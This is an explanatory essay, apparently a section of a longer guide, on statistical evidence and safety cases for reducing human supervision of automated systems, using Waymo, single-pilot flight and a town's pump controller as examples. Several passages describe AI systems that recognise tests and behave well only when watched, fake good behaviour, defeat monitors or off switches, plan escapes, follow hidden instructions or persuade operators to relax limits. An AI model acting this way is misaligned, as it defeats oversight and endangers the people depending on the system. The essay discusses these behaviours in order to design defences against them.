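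Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that the controller fails less than once in 10 million hours, and the town wants to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in a million. The most pessimistic distribution puts the 90 per cent right at one in 10 million. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above one in a million, where an unacceptable controller is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. After n clean hours, the town's confidence is

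0.9e<sup>−n/10,000,000</sup> ÷ (0.9e<sup>−n/10,000,000</sup> + 0.1e<sup>−n/1,000,000</sup>),

which reaches 95 per cent after about 830,000 hours.

| Engineers' confidence beforehand | Clean hours needed | Years at one plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None stated (3/n rule) | 3,000,000 | 342 |
| 50% | 3,270,000 | 373 |
| 80% | 1,730,000 | 198 |
| 90% | 830,000 | 95 |
| 94% | 214,000 | 24 |

The first row defines confidence slightly differently from the others, so a weak prior belief can appear to make things worse.

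*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. The table shows the same effect, but testing at one plant becomes feasible only when the engineers are already almost as confident as the town wants to be. The dispute is then about whether their confidence is justified. Several years of records from similar plants would be a decent reason for it, but a supplier's assurance would not. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect such claims to keep relying partly on expert judgement, and want assessors to treat the uncertainty in that judgement formally.

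### Waymo's 271 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the 3/n rule to self-driving cars in 2016. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so showing that a self-driving fleet was at least as safe would take about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

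Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
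| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human figures come from police reports of crashes in the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 per cent of them are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

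The published figures imply about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 58, and a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The data are much weaker on deaths, which Waymo counts together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of their test.

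Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reported that some safety advocates also considered the company's data incomplete. Waymo does its own analysis, although it publishes the underlying data and peer-reviewed journals have accepted its method. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the cars might compare less favorably with sober, attentive drivers. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day, that its five cities get little snow, and that its figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

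This is still strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than the average driver on ordinary streets in those cities. Before each release, Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether the cars are safe enough, rather than treating this evidence as proof (see *How safety arguments change as systems become more capable*).

### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a more modest reduction in supervision, in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

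*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines results from simulator tests, a pilot survey, interviews with manufacturers and a review of earlier studies. The researchers tested crews in an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and in an A350 simulator to study normal flight and equipment failures. In the concept they tested, the second pilot was away for 150 minutes.

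Pilots flying alone generally found the workload comfortable when nothing went wrong. After an interrupted rest period, crews handled an engine fire as well as they did otherwise, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. However, 80 per cent of crews in the A320 study reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

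The project then compared each thing the second pilot normally does with the proposed substitutes:

| What a second pilot does | What the researchers found |
| --- | --- |
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or asleep | A colleague took 90 seconds on average in an earlier simulation. No single instrument could detect every kind of incapacity |
| Checks decisions | One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected it after the second pilot returned |
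| Takes over quickly | A pilot who has just woken may be impaired for up to 35 minutes |
| Lets the other pilot leave the seat | Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their conclusion is about the existing evidence, and a future design might do better. The researchers could not judge whether some planned systems would fill the gaps, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA paused work on new rules until flight decks can match the safety that two pilots provide.

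More simulator sessions alone would not have provided enough evidence. Even if 30 crews had flown without a serious error, the result would still have been consistent, by the 3/n rule, with an error rate of about 10 per cent per flight. The excellent safety record of ordinary airliners could not supply the missing evidence either, because those aircraft fly with two pilots awake.

The town faces the same difficulty when it decides whether to remove its night operator. Suppose the controller proposes 17,520 actions in a year, an operator approves or rejects each one, and the tank never drains. The operator rejects 40 proposals, and the simulator shows that two of them would have drained the tank. Without the operator, the controller would have had two failures that year, or one every six months. The town should base its decision on that rate rather than on the supervised record.

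### Reducing supervision in stages

A utility can collect evidence before it removes a safeguard by moving through the four settings described in *Levels of autonomy*. The town's plan might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back a stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Simulated schedules stay within limits through every season | |
| Approval | No proposal that an operator rejected would have caused harm | Operators start approving deliberately bad test schedules |
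| Monitored operation | 30,000 hours across several plants without the fallback having to rescue the tank | The operator has to prevent a shortage |
| Unattended operation | Regular review, with no further stage | The fallback takes over unusually often, or an engineer can't arrive in time |

Each stage can also have a time limit based on the record so far. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a method that ties each stage of a deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will run without failure for a limited period. As the system operates safely for longer, the estimate improves and the deployment can expand.

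Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion can be 95 per cent confident, after one year without failure, of only another 19 days without one. The town might accept 50 per cent confidence, which would allow another year, if a failure meant an expensive electricity bill. It should want far more than 95 per cent if a failure could leave firefighters without water.

Waymo also works in stages. It first drives in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but only for employees, and then opens the service to the public. In July 2026, Waymo announced that four cities were about to enter the employee stage. It also put a specialist back on board for a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, despite the long record of its other cars.

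Before the town moves to a stage with less supervision, it should decide what would make it return to the previous one, because managers who have already cut the night shift will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Minor events are useful for this because they are common enough to count. Suppose the fallback normally takes over for some harmless reason twice a month. Six or more takeovers in a month would happen by chance only about once in five years, so the town could bring back an operator when there are six, provided it still has one available.

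Regulators can also withdraw permission for part of a job. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States. It reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents, so the regulator acted on a warning sign. The ban covered only freeways, which Waymo's published comparison with human drivers doesn't include, and let its service on ordinary streets continue.

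### Updates and changed surroundings

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, when the company changed its software to reduce the risk. Three more did so within days. Waymo had earlier updated its whole fleet, by November 2025, to stop its cars from passing school buses that had their stop signs out. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator is investigating whether that update worked, because most of the incidents it knows of happened afterwards.

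An update can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. If engineers know nothing else about the new version, they have to restart the count of operating hours. A controller that is updated every month accumulates at most 730 hours per version at one plant, which rules out only failures more frequent than about one every ten days. With 100 plants, the same month rules out failures more frequent than about one every 2.8 years.

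Evidence collected before a system changes can still be useful afterwards. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes methods for carrying it over when there is good reason to believe that the change was an improvement. The town could look for such a reason by running the new version on several years of logged data and comparing its decisions with the old version's. The old record remains relevant where they agree, so engineers can concentrate on the cases where they differ. But the logs can't show how the new version would handle a situation that never arose.

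The utility can do this only if it knows that something changed. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can update a model or switch on a new feature without the change going through the utility's approval process. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy with services to sell, but the risk is clear for a language model that runs on its supplier's computers. A utility could require the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before replacing it.

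The surroundings can change while the software stays the same. A new housing estate might raise evening demand beyond anything in the record, or a new pipe might make the tank drain faster. The town should therefore write down the conditions under which it collected its evidence, such as the range of demand and which pumps were working, and return to closer supervision when the system operates outside them.

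### Systems that can recognise a test

A clean record is also misleading if the system behaves differently during tests. Even a simple system can do this. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but the worry about advanced AI is that a capable model might learn to do something similar without anyone intending it.

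Suppose a system recognises a fraction d of its test hours and always behaves well in them. Only the other hours are evidence about how it behaves normally, so the upper bound becomes

3 ÷ ((1 − d) × n).

If the system recognises 90 per cent of its test hours as tests, the town needs 30 million clean hours instead of 3 million to show a failure rate below one per million hours. If it recognises all of them, no amount of testing can show this. The town is also unlikely to know what share the system recognises, and a more capable system may be better at spotting tests.

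Reducing supervision in stages is vulnerable to this problem because a person is watching at every stage before the last. A system that behaved well only under supervision could pass all of those stages, then fail once the town removed the operator.

The small pump controller has little opportunity to do this because none of its inputs depends on whether an operator is on shift. It might still behave differently in a simulator whose sensors never go wrong, but engineers can correct that by adding realistic faults.

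A language model doing the same job might find clues about whether it is being watched in its instructions, in the operators' messages, or in test data that look too neat. The town can remove some of these clues by giving the model the same inputs at every stage and never telling it who is on duty. It can also review real decisions at random, without notice, and give those reviews more weight than formal tests. But it can't list every clue a broadly capable model might notice, so a year of good behaviour is weaker evidence from the language model than from the small controller.

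## How safety arguments change as systems become more capable

Suppose the town's engineers have tested their pump controller, limited its actions and run it for a year. Before they remove the night operator, they still have to explain why these steps make the water supply safe enough. Engineers in several industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

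### Claims, evidence and scope

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A very short one for the pumps might read:

- Objective: the controller drains the fire reserve less than once in a million hours.
- Argument: the controller needs its automatic fallback less than once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback fails less than once in 100 demands.
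- Evidence: operating records for the controller and test results for the fallback.
- Scope: the town uses at most 150 cubic metres of water an hour, and no more than one pump is out of service.

Writing the argument out shows that nothing on the list rules out a shared cause that makes the controller and its fallback fail together. The case also stops applying if demand exceeds the stated limit, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

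In a safety case, the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### Four arguments that an advanced AI is safe

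In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to advanced AI. They focused on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and sorted the possible safety arguments into four kinds, which they compared to reasons for believing that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Why the diamond is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
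| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant who can't walk |
| Control | The AI couldn't cause one under the restrictions in place | The robber is in jail |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause one, but reliably behaves as intended | The robber is committed to obeying the law |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the AI to be safe | A trusted security manager vouches for the diamond |

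To show that an AI is unable to cause serious harm, a red team lists the ways it might do so if nobody restricted it. The team then designs safer "proxy tasks" that the AI would have to master before it could cause those harms. For example, an AI that can't set up an account on an online work site probably can't support itself on the internet. Developers also fine-tune the AI on these tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

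For a control argument, developers assume that some of the AI systems and their users will try as hard as they can to cause harm, then test whether the restrictions hold. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, a 78 per cent chance of getting caught and a 20 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. If the developers shut everything down after the first attempt they catch, the chance that an AI that keeps trying succeeds before then is

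0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.78) = 2.5 per cent.

The real chance could be higher, because the AI might learn from its unnoticed failures. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing it some practice attempts before measuring its success.

A trustworthiness argument depends on good behaviour continuing after the tests end. It could fail if the AI behaves badly on a rare input that no test included, or if it was faking good behaviour until it had a promising opportunity to do harm. A deference argument requires the same kind of evidence about the adviser, which must be honest as well as competent.

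Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as AI becomes more capable. Arguments from inability fail early because a very useful AI would probably have some dangerous skills. They think an AI able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could probably make enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Control becomes harder to demonstrate once the AI might devise an escape plan that the red team hasn't thought of, or produce work that is impractical for people to check. Developers would then have to rely on the AI's good behaviour. Eventually the evidence for good behaviour might also be too complicated for people to assess, so they would turn to AI advisers.

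The shift to different safety arguments as systems become more capable is a forecast, and the later arguments aren't ready to use. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful AI, and none received top marks on all three. They expect that strong trustworthiness arguments for advanced AI will require fundamental research.

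### Inability in the pump room

The small pump controller would fail every proxy task, since it can't write a sentence or open an account. But it could still leave a town without water for fighting fires, because people have already given it control of the pump.

Clymer and colleagues' definition of inability covers any realistic setting, which would include a pump room. The usual evidence for inability is weak for a pump controller, because proxy tasks measure skill and the controller's power comes from the equipment it is wired to. A safety case limited to catastrophes might also leave out a fire that kills ten people.

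The town can test the inability argument by working out what would happen if the controller chose the worst possible settings. Suppose one pump delivers 60 cubic metres an hour and three others deliver 40 each. The town uses 150 cubic metres an hour for five hours every evening and 100 at other times. At the start of the evening, the tank holds 600 cubic metres above the fire reserve. In the worst case, the controller leaves every pump it controls off, while the old rules run the others at full output.

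| Pumps the controller can switch | Hourly output of the other pumps | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The large one | 120 | The tank loses 150 cubic metres, then refills |
| The large one and one small one | 80 | The tank reaches its reserve after 17.5 hours |
| All four | 0 | The tank reaches its reserve after 4 hours |

The model is the same throughout. If it controls only the large pump, it can't drain the reserve whatever it does, so the town can make an inability argument for the installed system. The argument holds only while the three small pumps work. If one breaks, the other two deliver 80 cubic metres an hour and the tank again reaches its reserve in 17.5 hours. The town would have to examine other harms separately, since switching even one pump too often can damage pipes.

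Clymer and colleagues might call this a control argument, because it relies on restricting what the controller can reach. The label matters little for a small network that can't bypass its wiring. If the controller were a language model, the town would also have to show that the model couldn't find another way to reach the pumps.

### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why model tests and plant safety so often address different problems. It distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns a general model before anyone chooses a use for it, from downstream safety, which concerns a system where it is used. A humanoid robot in a care home, for example, needs limits on its force because it may touch frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to disable it before maintenance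 starts.

| | Upstream safety | Downstream safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people analyse | Dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or evading control | Hazards in one setting, and the faults that could cause them |
| Main methods | Capability tests, red teams, repeated improvement of the model | Tracing causes and effects, backup equipment, reliable components |
| What they could borrow | Analysis of hazards in context, layered protection, checks for shared failures | Knowledge of how general models fail, and continued testing as models change |

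One downstream method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers use prompt words to think of ways a process could go wrong. "Omission" might suggest a pump that fails to start, "commission" a pump that starts when the tank is full, "too much" excessive pressure, and "other than" dirty water.

An upstream finding becomes useful to the town once engineers can connect it to one of these events. Suppose researchers find that a model performs badly when conditions differ from its training data. McDermid and colleagues would ask what that means in a particular place, such as whether driving software that works in France would misread German road signs. For the town, the question might be whether a model tuned on records from flat towns would underestimate the pressure needed to serve its hill.

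A provider can't easily do this work for every customer in advance, because a general model has so many possible uses. McDermid and colleagues describe a product with far fewer, an electric car motor that manufacturers might fit to each wheel or only to the rear axle. They found that analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual design.

They are especially doubtful about deference. An AI adviser trained on the same data as the AI it judges may share its blind spots, so both could be wrong together. The risk is greater if the model has learned to game its evaluation. Clymer and colleagues also worry about shared errors, and suggest using different training data for models that monitor one another. That could help, but the town would need evidence that the models make different mistakes.

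### The 2026 critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers on advanced AI have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They object mainly to cases written around the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they also show how choices throughout the design reduce the chance of harm. An equivalent case for a language model would begin before training, for example with a decision about whether to include information on dangerous weapons in the training data. It would continue until the developer retired the model.

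They also want developers to identify hazards more consistently. They ask whether a badly specified goal, if it counts as a hazard, does so only once it threatens billions of dollars in damage. Developers should also record the risk that remains after each safeguard and name someone responsible for accepting it. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made.

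Safety engineers disagree on some remedies. Clymer and colleagues recommend that an independent team write a "risk case" against the system, for regulators to read beside the developer's safety case. McDermid and colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli, think this approach could have considerable merit. Feakins and colleagues, also including Habli, object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases.

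Lee, Zhu and colleagues provide a possible reply in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), published a few weeks before the critique. They argue that classical safety cases assume that engineers understand how components behave and that the same input always produces the same output. Developers of general AI discover many of its abilities only after training. Its behaviour also changes with its instructions and tools, and an outside provider may make updates that the owner doesn't control. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety cases that rely more on observed behaviour and are continually revised.

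Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for general AI, and doubt that mathematical proof will work for large general-purpose neural networks. But hazard analysis doesn't depend on a predictable model. The town's hazards come from its tanks, pipes and people, and engineers can list most of them before they know which software will run the pumps. Habli, Hawkins and Paterson (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, similarly propose one whole-system approach for both narrow and general AI.

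### A safety case for the purpose-built controller

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) describes how to build a safety case for a machine-learning component while developing the component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to systems that learn by trial and error, like the small pump controller. Developers first define the job and its safety requirements, then plan the training and testing, train the system, verify it and check it in its wider setting. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

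The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle. The developers ran 1,000 trials from random positions. The verification team then ran 500 more, plus 250 in which the vehicle started close to an obstacle.

| | Requirement | Developers' trials | Verifiers' random trials | Trials near the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
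| Average time steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed both sets of random trials but failed two requirements in the harder set, so Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the planning stage. Even the passes were weak evidence, because a vehicle with a true rate of 58 per cent could easily score 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials, and an average of 16 steps doesn't show that every trip stayed below 20.

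The outline below applies the approach to a purpose-built pump controller that switches all four pumps. It has the same objective and scope as the short case above.

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Engineers have found the important hazards | A HAZOP by water engineers, and records of past faults |
| The controller's score and limits cover those hazards | Simulated pressure, pipe wear and contamination |
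| The simulator matches the network closely enough | Comparisons with logged data, including broken pumps |
| The controller works in difficult conditions | Independent tests that start with a low tank and a failed pump |
| It can change only the pump switches | Inspection of the wiring and network connections |
| An independent monitor and fallback can protect the reserve | Tests with false sensor readings and failed pumps |
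| People can stop it and restore supply | Drills with the staff normally on duty |
| The evidence still applies | A fixed software version, and regular checks of demand and equipment |

### What a language-model agent adds

Suppose the town gives the same job to an agent built on a language model that runs on a provider's computers. The agent reads sensor data, manuals and staff messages, and sends a command to the pumps every half-hour. The objective and scope stay the same, and the town still has to support all eight claims. It also has to add these:

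| Added claim | Why the small controller doesn't need it | Evidence the town could seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider won't change the model without approval | The town keeps its own copy | A contract for a fixed version, and regular comparison tests |
| Losing the connection is harmless | It runs on site | Tests with slow replies and no connection |
| Only valid pump commands get through | It can produce nothing else | Tests with garbled and contradictory replies |
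| Messages and documents can't redirect it | It reads only numbers | Attempts to hide instructions in them |
| It can't act through other software | It has no tools or passwords | Inspection of its accounts and permissions |
| It can't defeat the monitor or off switch, even if it tries | It can't plan around them | A red team that tunes a copy of the model to defeat them |
| Tendencies from unrelated training don't affect its pumping | It trained only on pumps | Tests in unusual situations, and the provider's training records |
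| It behaves the same when nobody is watching | Its inputs don't show who is on duty | Unannounced reviews of real decisions |
| It won't talk operators into relaxing a limit | It can't talk | Drills in which it recommends something unsafe |
| The provider's safety tests are relevant to pumping | The town tests it for this job | An analysis that connects each result to a pumping hazard |
| Any AI that checks its work has different weaknesses | A simple monitor is enough | Tests on schedules that the agent got wrong |

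The claim about unrelated training is necessary because the fine-tuning experiments showed that bad examples in one field can change a model's behaviour in others. The list may also be incomplete, since a broadly capable model could fail in ways nobody has considered.

Research on industrial uses suggests that the extra claims about connections and commands address practical concerns. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) warns that reliance on a commercial cloud service is a barrier in plants where safety or fast responses matter. It suggests that LLM agents might begin as advisers. *From Detection to Action* (2026) finds that earlier systems rarely checked an AI's proposed actions against the plant's limits before carrying them out. It adds fixed checks, and a fallback for when the agent finds no acceptable plan.

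A town could avoid proving some of the added claims by limiting what the model controls. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of such systems, treats limiting a model's errors as more important than improving its average performance when the model's output reaches physical equipment. It favours keeping a certified controller and letting the language model adjust only that controller's settings. For example, the model could choose a target tank level between 700 and 900 cubic metres once a day, while the old rules still switched the pumps.

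With the limit in place, the worst target the model could set would be 700, well above the fire reserve of 400. The town would no longer need to know whether the model behaved differently when unwatched, provided the limit held and the model had no other way to affect the pumps or the staff. The town would give up some savings, but its safety case would be much easier to defend.

### What breaks when the system grows

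A more capable controller can invalidate the claim about the simulator even if the simulator doesn't change. Suppose the simulator overestimates the water in the tank by up to 50 cubic metres. The first controller never plans to go within 150 cubic metres of the fire reserve, so the error is harmless. A better controller learns to save money by going within 30 cubic metres, so the same error can cause it to use the reserve. If the system is a language model, greater capability also weakens the claim that it can't defeat the monitor. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which here would mean showing that the model fails even at easier versions of that task.

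A more general system's hazards are harder to list completely, even if it schedules pumps no better than the old one. A pump command can be wrong in only a few ways, but a general model could also send a misleading message or trigger actions in another program. McDermid and colleagues note that HAZOP works for conventional systems partly because their narrow scope lets engineers define what counts as a deviation. They think extending it to general AI will take more research.

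Suppose the town now lets its small controller adjust the chlorine dose. The controller has more authority, but its pumping skill hasn't changed and the old test results are still accurate. The claim that it can change only the pump switches is now false. The hazard list doesn't cover poisoning, and the monitor measures only the water level, so it could show a full, safe tank while the water became dangerous to drink. The town needs a new hazard analysis and a chlorine limit that the controller can't override.

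A safety claim that is true of each town separately can fail when towns share a service and a power line. Suppose ten neighbouring towns use the same cloud-based agent, and each falls back on its old pumping rules if the service fails. The service goes down while the agent is delaying pumping in all ten towns until electricity is cheaper. The old rules then start the pumps in every town at once, adding 3 megawatts to a shared power line with only 2 megawatts to spare, so the line disconnects and all the pumps stop.

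Each town's fallback may have passed a proper test, because the line can easily supply one extra town. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues assess interactions between systems in a separate step, but someone has to be responsible for that step. A water regulator could review all ten cases without learning about the power line. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators look for failures that cross sectors, while water, transport and other regulators continue to assess individual systems.
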